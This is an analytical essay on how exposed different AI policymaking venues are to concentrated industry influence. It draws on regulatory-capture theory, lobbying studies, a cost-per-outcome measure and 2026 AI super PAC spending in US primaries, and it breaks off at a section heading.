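# Which Venues of AI Policymaking Are Most Exposed to Concentrated Industry Influence

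## Policy venues, concentrated interests and capture

Legislatures are the most visible source of rules for artificial intelligence (AI), but there are many others. A policy venue is a place where people make binding or practically binding decisions about AI, under its own rules on who may take part. Venues differ in their exposure, which is how easily a motivated interest, such as a few AI companies, can change a venue's decisions, whether or not anyone has yet done so. Six venues outside the legislature make many of these decisions.

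In the United States, a party's voters choose its general election candidate in a primary, though some states let any voter take part. Independent groups can spend unlimited amounts to persuade these voters. Primaries don't enact rules, but in a district that one party always wins, the primary decides who will vote on AI bills in the legislature.

Agencies fill in the details of statutes. Under the US notice-and-comment procedure, officials publish a proposed rule, invite written comments from anyone, and must consider them before issuing the final rule. That rule is binding, much like a statute, unless a court strikes it down or a later government repeals it.

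Technical standards bodies are mostly private organisations whose committees write specifications by consensus. Many of the experts on these committees work for the companies that will use the specifications. Standards are formally voluntary, but some laws rely on them. In the European Union, a company that follows certain standards has a legal advantage in showing that it has obeyed the law.

Judges, and sometimes juries, decide court cases. The parties argue the case, and outsiders may ask to file written arguments called amicus briefs. A judgment binds the parties, and a higher court's reading of the law also binds the courts beneath it.

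Government purchasing offices choose suppliers and write contract terms. Bidders take part in this process, but the general public mostly does not. A contract binds only those who sign it, but a large customer's conditions can shape a product that the supplier then sells to everyone.

In international forums such as AI summits and the United Nations, governments negotiate while companies and civil society groups attend as guests or observers. Most of the resulting declarations have no legal force, but treaties bind the states that ratify them.

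### Why small groups out-organise large ones

A concentrated interest is a small number of actors who each gain or lose a great deal from a decision. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why such groups tend to beat a public whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a rule gives two companies $50 million each and costs ten million customers $10 each, so the total gain equals the total loss. Either company would profit from a successful $5 million campaign for the rule, even if it paid the full cost. A customer who paid for a successful campaign against the rule would save only $10. In general, if *n* people share a gain *V* equally, one of them will bear a cost *C* alone only if *V*/*n* is larger than *C*, which becomes less likely as the group grows. Each member of a large group also does better by letting somebody else pay, which economists call free riding.

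Large groups do sometimes organise. The entry on collective action in the New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics gives two conditions, either of which can be enough for a group to act: small numbers, or "selective incentives", which are rewards or penalties that reach only the individuals who do or do not contribute, such as the insurance a trade union gives its members. The sociologist Pamela Oliver, in *Paradox of Group Size*, questioned whether size is a disadvantage at all. Empirical work often finds more collective action in larger groups, and she thought this made sense because they have more resources and more potential contributors. On this view, a large public needs only a few members who care a great deal and have the means to contribute. This matters for AI policy because a handful of wealthy donors can speak for a diffuse interest, and a count of companies alone would miss them.

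George Stigler applied this reasoning to government in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), arguing that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation and has it run mainly for its own benefit. Industries seek direct subsidies, control over the entry of rivals, measures that help or hurt related products, and price-fixing. He expected them usually to prefer entry control to cash, because a subsidy would attract new firms to share it. His example was oil import quotas, which cost consumers at least $5 billion a year, although the industry would have been just as satisfied with $2.5 billion in cash. He argued that voters put up with this because learning about each policy takes more effort than the policy's cost to them justifies, while the industry can supply a political party with votes and money. The nearest AI counterpart to his entry control would be a licensing requirement for training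 large models.

Stigler's evidence was weaker than his thesis required. He found that American states in the early 1930s set looser weight limits for trucks where farmers owned more trucks, where railways competed with them less and where roads were better. For four-wheel trucks, the three factors together accounted for about half of the variation between states. But he attributed the effect of road quality to the public's concern about damage to highways, which has little to do with industry influence. He also tested his theory on when states began to license eleven occupations, from barbers to lawyers. Nine of his 22 estimates were statistically significant, all in the direction he predicted, and he conceded that the results were "not robust". A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. The label "regulatory capture" came from others,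 and Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase in the article.

Arguments about AI still rely heavily on this theory. In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), the law professor Gregory Dickinson combines Olson and Stigler to predict that companies such as Google and Facebook will shape the statutes and agency rules meant to restrain them, and he prefers to leave AI mostly to general law that judges develop case by case. This ranking of venues comes from theory, but Olson's reasoning also applies to courts, because a company with a great deal at stake can afford more lawsuits and better lawyers than a customer with $10 at stake.

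### Wilson's grid

The political scientist James Q. Wilson doubted that capture was the norm. In the late 1970s he sent students into government agencies to test the theory, according to Contemporary Thinkers' account of his 1980 book *The Politics of Regulation*, which covers nine regulatory programmes. Wilson's own contribution was to ask who bears the costs of a policy as well as who benefits. The examples below come from Stanford's teaching sheet *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*.

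| | Concentrated benefits | Spread-out benefits |
|---|---|---|
| **Concentrated costs** | Interest-group politics: organised groups fight each other (telecommunications) | Entrepreneurial politics: somebody must rouse the public against an organised opponent (closing loopholes) |
| **Spread-out costs** | Client politics: the beneficiary meets little resistance (river and harbour projects) | Majoritarian politics: no small group has much reason to fight (welfare increases) |

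Stigler's account fits the client politics cell. Two rules connected with the EU AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, belong in different cells. A duty on developers of the most capable models to test them and manage their risks belongs under entrepreneurial politics, because a few companies bear the cost and everybody shares the benefit. An exemption from such duties belongs under client politics, because a few companies save money and the public bears a small extra risk that few people will ever notice. *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson, 1980) explains that Wilson sorted policies as changes from what went before. Repealing the exemption would therefore belong in the same cell as the duty.

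Other concentrated interests besides AI companies have a stake in AI policy. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists education, health care, finance, law and the media among the entrenched groups whose income AI threatens. A rule on whether a chatbot may give legal advice is a case of interest-group politics, since it pits AI companies against lawyers. Influence also depends on the venue. A testing requirement may draw headlines while a legislature debates it but almost none when a committee later decides what counts as a test, and by then the companies may be the only ones still paying attention.

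### Participation, influence and capture

People often confuse participation, influence and capture. A company participates in policymaking when it attends proceedings, comments, meets officials or files a brief. It has influence when its effort changes the outcome. Capture means that industry, by its own action, has persistently turned rules away from the public interest and towards its own.

Two experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) independently said that Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who became a shareholder in and adviser to the French AI company Mistral, had lobbied for a provision in the AI Act that would have exempted Mistral from regulatory requirements. This establishes participation. Establishing influence would require evidence that the lobbying changed the text, since European governments already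 had their own reasons to shield a local company. Establishing capture would also require evidence that the change hurt the public and was part of a pattern.

Daniel Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, wrote the most careful test for the last of these claims. Anyone who alleges capture should

- state a model of the public interest that evidence or argument could defeat;
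- show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- show that the industry acted, and intended, to bring the shift about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Showing that an industry benefited from a policy is not enough to establish capture. Stigler proposed inferring a law's real purpose from who gained by it, but almost any policy makes somebody richer. Evidence of motive is also insufficient. In 1892 the railway lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railway president advising against seeking repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, because he expected the commission it had created to adopt the railways' view in time. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of early capture, but Carpenter and Moss note that it proves only that one interested observer predicted capture.

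They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, industry pressure has made a regulation less valuable, but the public is still better off with it than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or entirely replaced. Capture can loosen rules, which they call corrosive capture, as well as tighten them against newcomers.

The test is hard to apply to a company that asks for regulation. Suppose a large developer already checks its models for dangerous abilities before release, and asks lawmakers to require the same of every developer. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed disagreed about why companies make such requests. One thought that some companies sincerely put public safety first. Another suspected that they want to write their existing practice into law, which adds no cost for them and forces competitors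 up to the same level. Both could be true of the same company. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's observation that rules with real safety benefits can still favour big firms, as US drug approval does because established companies can bear its cost more easily than small innovators.

Under one model of the public interest, mandatory AI safety checks benefit the public if they prevent more harm than they cost in money and lost competition. Evidence could show this to be wrong, for instance by finding that the checks miss most dangers. If an AI company lobbies for checks on only the most capable models, and the checks work, there is no capture even if the company gains an edge over its rivals, because the policy still serves the public interest. The company might also persuade lawmakers to require a particular testing method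 that makes nobody safer and that only its own staff can run. That clause would indicate capture if drafts or correspondence showed that the company sought it for that advantage, and if lawmakers would probably not have written it anyway. Even then, the capture would be weak, because the law as a whole would still help the public and a single clause is not the repeated pattern that Carpenter and Moss's definition requires.

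Whether industry influence counts as capture depends heavily on how one defines the public interest. Someone who cares most about open competition would draw the line earlier. Specialists disagree about what the public interest requires. When Wei and colleagues asked their interviewees what AI regulation should achieve, the answers included 14 distinct goals, and only preventing harm came up in nearly every interview (15 of 17).

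### Two studies of industry influence on AI policy

Wei and colleagues held those 17 interviews in January and February 2024, before any rules for general-purpose AI were in force in the United States, Britain or the European Union. The interviewees included current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. The researchers did not approach anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. They showed each expert a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which ones mattered in AI.

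| Channel | What it involves | Interviews naming it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding and partnerships that shape research | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing only flattering ones | 9 |
| Status | Deference to executives' expertise and standing | 7 |
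| Media capture | Sponsored content, jointly hosted events | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money and favours | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delaying work, for instance in standards bodies | 1 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more than they can assess | 1 |

Most interviewees did not think that industry had captured American AI policy. They worried more that rules would be too weak or never be adopted than that rules would keep out new competitors, as Stigler described. Only three discussed such entry barriers, and one of them said the barriers mean little when a training run costs a billion dollars. The sample was small and not random, and the findings are dated. For example, the low count for donations comes from early 2024, and another expert expected donations to become more important.

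Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture and looked for them in 100 news articles. Twenty-five articles came from the researchers' own collection, and 75 were Reuters reports from three periods around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the AI Act. Two people coded each article. They found 249 instances, most often of efforts to shape public debate or of companies evading or stretching existing law. Working separately, the two coders chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion.

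Birhane and colleagues use "capture" much more broadly than Carpenter and Moss do. Their list includes lobbying, sponsoring events, hyping a technology and complaining of unfair treatment, all of which a company can do without changing a rule. They state that their results do not show how these activities affect regulation. Most of the 249 instances they document are participation, but some involve conduct, such as breaking the law, that may call for enforcement whether or not anyone influenced a rule.

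Neither study can rank venues, and small samples are only part of the reason. Wei and colleagues sorted their answers by channel, and a channel such as agenda-setting can operate in an agency, a standards committee or an election campaign. Fifteen mentions of a channel show that experts notice it, but not whether or where it changes outcomes. The news study has a more awkward problem, because its results depend heavily on how the articles were chosen. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the hand-gathered articles and 3% of the Reuters ones, so these figures are a poor measure of how much lobbying took place. A standards committee that no reporter covers would not appear in the data at all, even though low public attention may make it cheap to influence. Neither study recorded what a company spent, how much its effort improved its chances or whether the result survived later review, all of which are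 needed to estimate the cost of a lasting outcome.

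## How to measure a venue's exposure

Spending, added chance and survival combine into a single price. Let *c* be the money an interest spends to get an outcome it wants, *p* the amount its effort adds to the chance of that outcome, and *d* the chance that the outcome survives later review. Then

cost per lasting outcome = *c* / (*p* × *d*)

Suppose a company could run the same $1 million campaign a hundred times, and each run raised its chance of success by ten percentage points. It would win about ten outcomes it would otherwise have missed. If half of those survived, the company would have paid $100 million for five lasting outcomes, or $20 million each. A real company runs the campaign only once, so this price is an average and doesn't guarantee an outcome. The lower the price of a lasting outcome in a venue, the more exposed that venue is.

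The money *c* includes salaries, lawyers, travel and advertising as well as lobbyists' fees. The largest item may not appear in any lobbying register, for example when an engineer spends a third of the working week on committee business. The added chance *p* is the chance with the effort minus the chance without it. A company that wins 60% of its disputes, and would have won 55% without the effort, has a *p* of 0.05. The value of *d* depends on how long an outcome has to last to count. Five years is a sensible period for AI, since the technology may make a rule obsolete before anybody repeals it. If the government would have adopted the same rule two years later anyway, the campaign has no remaining effect after five years.

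Prices are comparable only for outcomes of similar value. A changed definition in a technical standard will nearly always cost less than a federal statute, but it is usually worth less too. The cleanest way to compare venues is to choose one outcome, such as relief from a particular testing duty, and estimate what it would cost to get it from a legislature, an agency, a standards committee or a court. A company can expect to profit when the outcome is worth more to it than the price, which is Olson's condition with uncertainty added.

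The numbers in these three examples are inventions, there only to show the arithmetic.

| Invented example | *c* | *p* | *d* | Cost per lasting outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two engineers sit on a standards committee for three years | $1.2 million | 0.25 | 0.8 | $6 million |
| A company runs a comment campaign on a proposed agency rule | $300,000 | 0.05 | 0.6 | $10 million |
| A group spends on a primary election to help pass one law | $10 million | 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001 | 1 | $10 billion |

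In the primary example, the campaign adds 0.10 to the chance of winning one seat, and holding that seat adds 0.01 to the chance that the law passes, so *p* is their product, 0.001. The comment campaign has the smallest budget of the three, but the engineers' expected cost of getting their outcome is lower because they are much more likely to change the text.

The order of the engineers and the comment campaign could easily change. If the engineers add 0.10 to the chance of success instead of 0.25, their price rises to $15 million and they become more expensive than the comment campaign. The primary campaign is a thousand times more expensive than the comment campaign, so a modest error in *p* could not close that gap, though a mistake about how elections work might. A legislator votes on many bills, and a well-publicised defeat may frighten colleagues who never faced the campaign. If that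 fear added 0.10 to the chance of getting the law, the primary campaign's price would fall to $100 million.

### What moves the price

Six features most affect how hard it is for industry to influence a venue: the resources needed to take part, the number of decision-makers, the presence of organised opponents, dependence on industry information, how easily decisions can be reversed, and salience, meaning public attention to a decision.

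Submitting a written comment to an agency can cost almost nothing, while taking part in a standards committee can take several years of an expert's time. A high entry cost raises *c*, which by itself makes a venue less exposed, but it also keeps out opponents with less money, which raises *p* for those who can afford to enter. A rich company may therefore spend less per outcome at an expensive venue than at a free one.

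The number of deciders affects *p*. Persuading most of a ten-person committee takes fewer meetings than persuading majorities in both houses of Congress. But the more people who have to agree, the easier it is to block a proposal, because an opponent needs only enough of them to refuse. *p* can therefore differ greatly between passing a rule and blocking it in the same venue, and a company that likes the current rules only needs to block changes.

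Organised opponents lower *p*, and Wilson's grid predicts few of them where a policy's costs are spread across many people. Dependence on industry information raises *p*, because officials who cannot check a company's technical claims must either trust them or do without the information. In AI, this dependence is strongest for facts that only the developer has, such as its internal test results.

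Ease of reversal determines *d*. Pepper Culpepper, a political scientist at Oxford, described two contrasting cases in an interview with Grossmann (2026), *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act to regulate banks. In 2018 it exempted more of the smaller banks from some of the requirements, including Silicon Valley Bank, which had its own crisis in 2023. California's privacy campaigners guarded against this kind of weakening. The state legislature passed a privacy law in 2018, partly to avoid a ballot measure that it would have had less power to change. Large companies then tried to weaken the law. Alastair Mactaggart, the property developer behind the original measure, put a second one on the 2020 ballot, under which later amendments could only strengthen the law. About 56% of voters approved it. That clause raised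 *d* for the campaigners and made the law harder for companies to weaken.

### Salience and quiet politics

Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2010) studies how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan regulated hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. In all four countries, managers of large firms got the rules they preferred, often against substantial political opposition. The closing chapter, "Business Power and Democratic Politics", concludes that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". Politicians have a reason to resist business when voters care about an issue. When voters don't, managers can rely on good lobbyists, on legislators and journalists who defer to their expertise, and on places on the committees that draft the rules.

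One of Culpepper's examples is the Peters Committee, which met in the Netherlands in 1997 to write a voluntary code of good corporate governance. According to *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of his book, a former chief executive chaired the committee, and its members came from an association of listed companies, the pension funds and the Amsterdam stock exchange, with nobody from the unions. Dutch companies ignored its forty recommendations. Finance scholars treat this as a textbook failure of self-regulation, but Culpepper points out that managers kept what they most wanted, their defences against takeovers.

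The Peters Committee shows business winning when few people were watching, but not what would have happened if more had been. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation comes closer to a test because public attention rose while legislators were still working on the text. By Culpepper's account, Google had more lobbyists working on the bill than the European Commission had officials, and amendments were adding loopholes. In June 2013 Edward Snowden revealed how closely large technology companies had worked with American and British intelligence agencies. European voters were furious, and the European Parliament turned the weakened bill into what Culpepper calls the toughest privacy regulation in the world. This fits his theory well, but the leaks also changed what people thought of the companies, so public attention may not be the whole explanation. Timing also helped, because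 the EU already had a bill under way. The Obama administration had no privacy bill ready when the leaks came, and its later proposal failed.

Culpepper's theory predicts that business will struggle in a national vote, because it puts the question to the whole electorate. His *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021), which looks back at the theory, describes Swiss votes in which business was united. Business lost on immigration and executive pay, as predicted, but won on a proposed inheritance tax. Business associations argued that the tax would kill small and medium-sized firms, and the press took up the argument, which helped turn the public against the tax.

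A better version of the theory is that attention makes business's success depend on public opinion. Mark A. Smith's study of more than 2,000 issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, had taken a position is consistent with this. According to a summary in the journal American Affairs, the Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. When the public has no settled opinion about the remedy, attention may change little. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX failed, for example, Republicans and Democrats agreed that its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was guilty of fraud. But left-leaning news outlets blamed weak regulation while right-leaning ones blamed his character, and the scandal did not bring the reform that advocates had hoped for.

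Salience can also rise suddenly. *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* (Culpepper, Lee and Shandler, 2026) reports a survey experiment in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. Some participants read news coverage of the 2018 Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained Facebook users' data. In all four countries, these readers became more supportive of regulating technology companies and rated the issue as more important. The experiment measured opinions, not changes in law, but it suggests that a price measured in a quiet year is provisional. A scandal can raise the price of the next outcome and lower *d* for those that a company has already won.

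### How far the added chance can be known

The most serious objection to this measure is that nobody can observe *p* directly. A bill passes or fails once, and no one sees what would have happened without the lobbying. Participants' accounts are also unreliable, because lobbyists have reason to exaggerate their effect to clients, and officials have reason to deny it.

Economists have nevertheless estimated it. Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, tracked 538 proposed energy policies through the US Congress of 2007–2008. She followed each policy from bill to bill, because legislators often drop a provision from one bill and insert it into another. A solar tax credit, for example, failed as part of an energy bill and became law in the bank bailout. She found that one lobbying group would have to spend $3 million or more to change a policy's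 chance of enactment by 1.2 percentage points, assuming no other group lobbied. That implies a price of at least $250 million per enacted policy, before accounting for *d*. Lobbying was still profitable on average, with returns of 137–152%, because the average policy was worth over $500 million to a group.

Disclosure reports give each group's total spending without dividing it among policies, so Kang based her estimate on the assumption that groups spend on each policy until another dollar would bring back only a dollar of expected benefit. If lobbyists misjudge their chances, her figure for *p* is off too. In *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment* (2015), a summary for general readers, she adds that the study does not measure how lobbying shapes which proposals reach Congress.

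Standards committees and purchasing offices rarely leave records that support such an estimate, so it is reasonable to use a range for *p* and rank two venues only when their price ranges do not overlap. If the invented engineers add between 0.05 and 0.5 to the chance of success, their price lies between $3 million and $30 million. If the comment campaign adds between 0.01 and 0.1, its price lies between $5 million and $50 million. These ranges overlap too much to tell which venue is more exposed, but both are far cheaper than the invented primary campaign, even at its lower price of $100 million. Drafts from before and after a company's intervention, and close votes decided by one member, can narrow the range for *p*.

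### When companies oppose one another

AI companies often disagree about policy, but their spending only partly cancels out. Kang estimated that competing lobbies cancelled 20% of the direct effects of lobbying on energy policy, even though that sector has several well-funded rivals, including coal, oil and gas, nuclear and renewables.

Equal spending on both sides need not have equal effect. In 2009 the US House of Representatives passed the Waxman–Markey climate bill, which would have created a national market in emission permits, but the bill failed in the Senate. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying for or against it, according to the University of Chicago's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*. The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode used share prices to predict which listed firms would gain or lose from the bill, then compared the predictions with the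 firms' lobbying records. The expected winners outspent the expected losers, but the losers' lobbying was more effective. EPIC, the university's energy policy institute, reports that lobbying as a whole cut the bill's chance of passing from 55% to 42%. Both percentages are model estimates. The study also found that each extra million spent on lobbying had less effect than the one before.

Whether AI companies' efforts cancel out depends on the question. If two developers back rival testing methods, each makes it more expensive for the other to win. But if both would prefer no mandatory testing at all, their money adds up, and the public gains nothing from their rivalry. Open divisions can still help a government that already has public support, which in Culpepper's view can play companies off against one another. When Britain imposed new structural rules on its large banks after the financial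 crisis, the banks stopped defending their common interests and each fought over its own problems.

### Information that improves a rule

Another objection is that it may be a good sign when a venue is easy to influence. The formula treats an engineer who corrects a mistaken threshold in a safety test the same as one who inserts a loophole, because both change the outcome. If a committee is easy to influence because it listens to people who know the subject, making it harder to influence could make its rules worse.

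This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats exposure as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss's test addresses whether a particular change harmed the public. But officials who cannot check what a company tells them may accept its loopholes along with its corrections. With a second source, they can reduce that risk and still use the company's information.

AI policymakers often have a source of information other than industry. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 requests from US federal agencies and counted the evidence each comment cited. At equal length, comments from universities and civil society groups contained more than twice as many citations as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. The researchers conclude that their data give little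 support to the idea that companies gain control through superior information by using public comments alone.

The finding covers only part of the evidence regulators need, because citation counts leave out companies' unpublished test results and logs of dangerous incidents. Companies can also decide which of those facts to release. An agency can therefore learn what the research literature contains with little help from industry, but it may have to rely on companies to learn how an unreleased model behaves. Powers to inspect models or commission independent tests would reduce that dependence.

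### Why so little money?

If influence were cheap, companies should be buying far more of it. In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why there was so little money in US politics. Campaign spending that year was about $200 million, while hundreds of billions of dollars in public spending and regulatory costs were at stake. *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) describes a similar gap in 2000, when candidates, parties and organisations raised and spent $3 billion on the elections and the federal government spent $2 trillion.

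By one estimate, $192,000 in contributions from the sugar industry turned a likely 203–210 defeat in a 1985 House vote into a 267–146 victory that saved the sugar subsidy, which was worth more than $5 billion to the industry over five years. If such returns were typical, every large company would be a heavy donor. Yet 40% of the Fortune 500 did not have a political action committee (PAC), a fund through which a company's managers can give limited sums to candidates. Only 4% of PAC contributions to congressional candidates were at or near the legal limit of $10,000.

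Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded that contributions usually achieve much less than the sugar story implies. They reviewed nearly 40 studies of money and votes in Congress. In about three out of four instances, contributions had no statistically significant effect or had the opposite of the expected effect. They also analyzed House members' votes on bills important to the Chamber of Commerce between 1978 and 1994. In a simple model, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs moved a member's voting score by at most two points out of 100, whereas replacing a member with one from the other party moved it by more than 30. When they compared each legislator's scores over time, the effect of money disappeared.

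They argued that most donors are consumers of politics and expect no return. Individuals supplied about $2.4 billion of the $3 billion, in gifts averaging $115, much as they might give to charity. Even the top executives in their sample gave only about 0.05% of their annual pay, close to the share of national income that went to campaigns as a whole.

That explains much of the puzzle for campaign contributions in 2000, but it applies less well to other kinds of spending and other venues. Most of the studies examined recorded votes, which come late in the life of a bill, and 387 of Kang's 538 energy policies never reached the floor of either house. Studies of votes therefore miss the influence of interest groups that kill or rewrite proposals in committee. Outside spending has also changed. In the 2000 cycle, PACs spent only $20 million on independent campaigning for or against candidates.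 Super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with candidates, arrived about a decade later, and AI companies and their critics have since used them.

Lobbying budgets raise the same puzzle today. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million on influencing EU technology rules in 2025, according to the campaign group SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*. That is little for five of the world's largest companies, and it would pay for itself if it added about 3.5 percentage points to the chance of a lasting change worth €1 billion to them. We can't tell from the total whether they stopped there because further influence was too expensive or because €35 million was enough. So a venue where companies spend little may be one of the hardest to influence or one of the easiest.

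## Primary elections

Super PACs focused on AI spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 US elections, according to Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*. Most of that money went to primaries, where it seems to take less money to influence the result. Far fewer people vote in primaries than in general elections, so a few thousand votes can decide the nomination. The candidates all belong to one party, so voters can't use party labels to choose between them. When a member retires from a safe seat, several little-known candidates often compete for the nomination that will decide who wins the seat, and one outside group can pay for a large share of the advertising.

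The law sets no ceiling on that share, because in 2010 the Supreme Court ruled that the government cannot limit independent campaign spending. Three months later a federal appeals court used the ruling to allow super PACs, as LegBranch's *Interest groups are out-performing the parties in congressional primaries* explains. In an early case in Nebraska, Joe Ricketts, the founder of the stockbroker Ameritrade, paid for a late burst of advertising in a Republican Senate primary, and his candidate, Deb Fischer, won. The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, judged that he had secured her victory "for a mere $200,000", though she was already rising before the ads ran.

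### What campaigning does to voters

Field experiments provide better evidence. In these, a campaign contacts a random selection of voters, and researchers compare them with similar voters it did not contact. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combines 40 earlier studies and reports nine new ones. The table gives its average effects for the earlier studies, in percentage points of support among the voters contacted.

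| Type of election and timing | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | +0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, effect measured at once | +2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, effect measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary | +4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | +3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

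An effect of 0.13 points means that a campaign persuades about one voter in 800. Kalla and Broockman argue that the effect is so small because party labels largely determine how people vote in a general election. By the last weeks, voters have heard what they care to know, and nearly all of them return to their own party. One of the researchers' experiments tests the label's effect fairly directly. In 2016, canvassers in North Carolina left leaflets about the partisan race for governor and an officially nonpartisan race for a state Supreme Court seat. The leaflets raised support for the court candidate by about nine points and for the candidate for governor by about 3.5 points, an effect too small to distinguish from zero.

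The figure for primaries is uncertain because it rests on only seven estimates and its interval includes zero. The two most precise estimates, for automated phone calls and for mail, are only 0.4 and 1.4 points. Small studies with very uncertain results pull the average up, especially one that found a 42-point effect from visits by the candidate in person, which a super PAC is not allowed to arrange. None of the seven tested television or online advertising, on which the AI groups spent heavily. In Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor, door-to-door canvassing raised support for the favoured candidate by about 11 points a week later and by about nine points in the last week of the campaign, although the later estimate could be due to chance.

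Even a small effect can matter when few people vote. Suppose 60,000 people vote in a primary, and a group's mail reaches half of them and wins over 1.4% of those it reaches. That is 420 voters, and if they all leave the main rival, the gap between the two candidates changes by 840 votes. In a general election with 300,000 voters, mail that reached half of them and won over 0.13% of those would move only 195 voters.

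Studies of outside spending also suggest that it has modest effects. Kenkel and Meisels note that research on congressional races has generally found limited effects. The 2010 Supreme Court ruling changed the law in only some states, and Klumpp, Mialon and Williams (2012) used this variation to find that the ruling raised Republicans' chance of winning state legislative elections by two to three percentage points.

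### Two AI networks

The AI money in 2026 came mostly from two rival networks, each with one super PAC for Democratic races and one for Republican races.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light regulation under one national standard | Stronger safeguards, with more room for state laws |
| Best-known donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg Brockman | Anthropic, Dario Amodei |
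| Democratic arm | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Republican arm | American Mission | Defending Our Values |

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with $75 million from four people. Andreessen and Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave $25 million. The network said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), but filings described by The Texas Tribune show somewhat more than $50 million for the same months. The difference may consist of pledges, or of money in affiliates that do not report to the Federal Election Commission. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that by April the network put its total above $140 million.

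Public First said it had raised $80 million by the end of June. Its central organisation is a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors, but Anthropic announced it had given $20 million. Anthropic stipulated that the gift could not be used for elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). That condition probably constrains the network less than it seems, because $20 million for public education frees other donations for campaigning. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave another $1 million.

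The networks differ less on policy than one would expect from the money involved. Both accept some regulation and want protections for children online. They disagree most about whether a federal law should override state laws.

### The March primaries

In early March, Leading the Future backed three Republicans for House seats in Texas and North Carolina, and all three won their nominations. It spent about $747,000 on Chris Gober, a lawyer running for an open seat near Austin, and its money paid for nearly half of the advertising on his behalf. It spent about $511,000 on Jessica Steinmann, also in Texas, and about $500,000 on Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina.

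Valerie Foushee's primary, held the same night, may be the likeliest case of AI money deciding a seat. Public First spent $1.6 million on Foushee, a sitting Democratic member of Congress from North Carolina, who finished little more than 1,000 votes ahead, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). She would have lost without the money if it moved about 600 voters to her from her nearest rival, but nobody can check whether it did.

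In Illinois later that month, the networks backed opposite sides. Think Big spent more than $1 million supporting the former congressman Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost, and Jobs and Democracy spent about $1 million against him. Brown (2026), in *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois's Democratic primaries*, reported that the two industries mostly lost there, but most of the money came from crypto. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, spent more than $10 million against Juliana Stratton, who won the Senate nomination, and nearly $2.5 million against La Shawn Ford, who won a House nomination.

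The ads rarely mentioned AI. American Mission introduced Gober to Texan Republicans as a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior", and alluded to AI only by mentioning his support for investment in technology to "defeat China". In Illinois, tech-funded ads promised to fight the Trump administration. The committees' names also revealed little about their purpose. An exception, according to NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*, was an early ad that attacked Alex Bores, a Democrat in New York, for supporting AI regulation. If most voters distrusted AI, as polls suggested, a group could do better by talking about what primary voters already liked. Because Gober's ads barely touched on AI, a victory for him is almost no evidence of what voters in his district think of AI policy.

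### New York's 12th district

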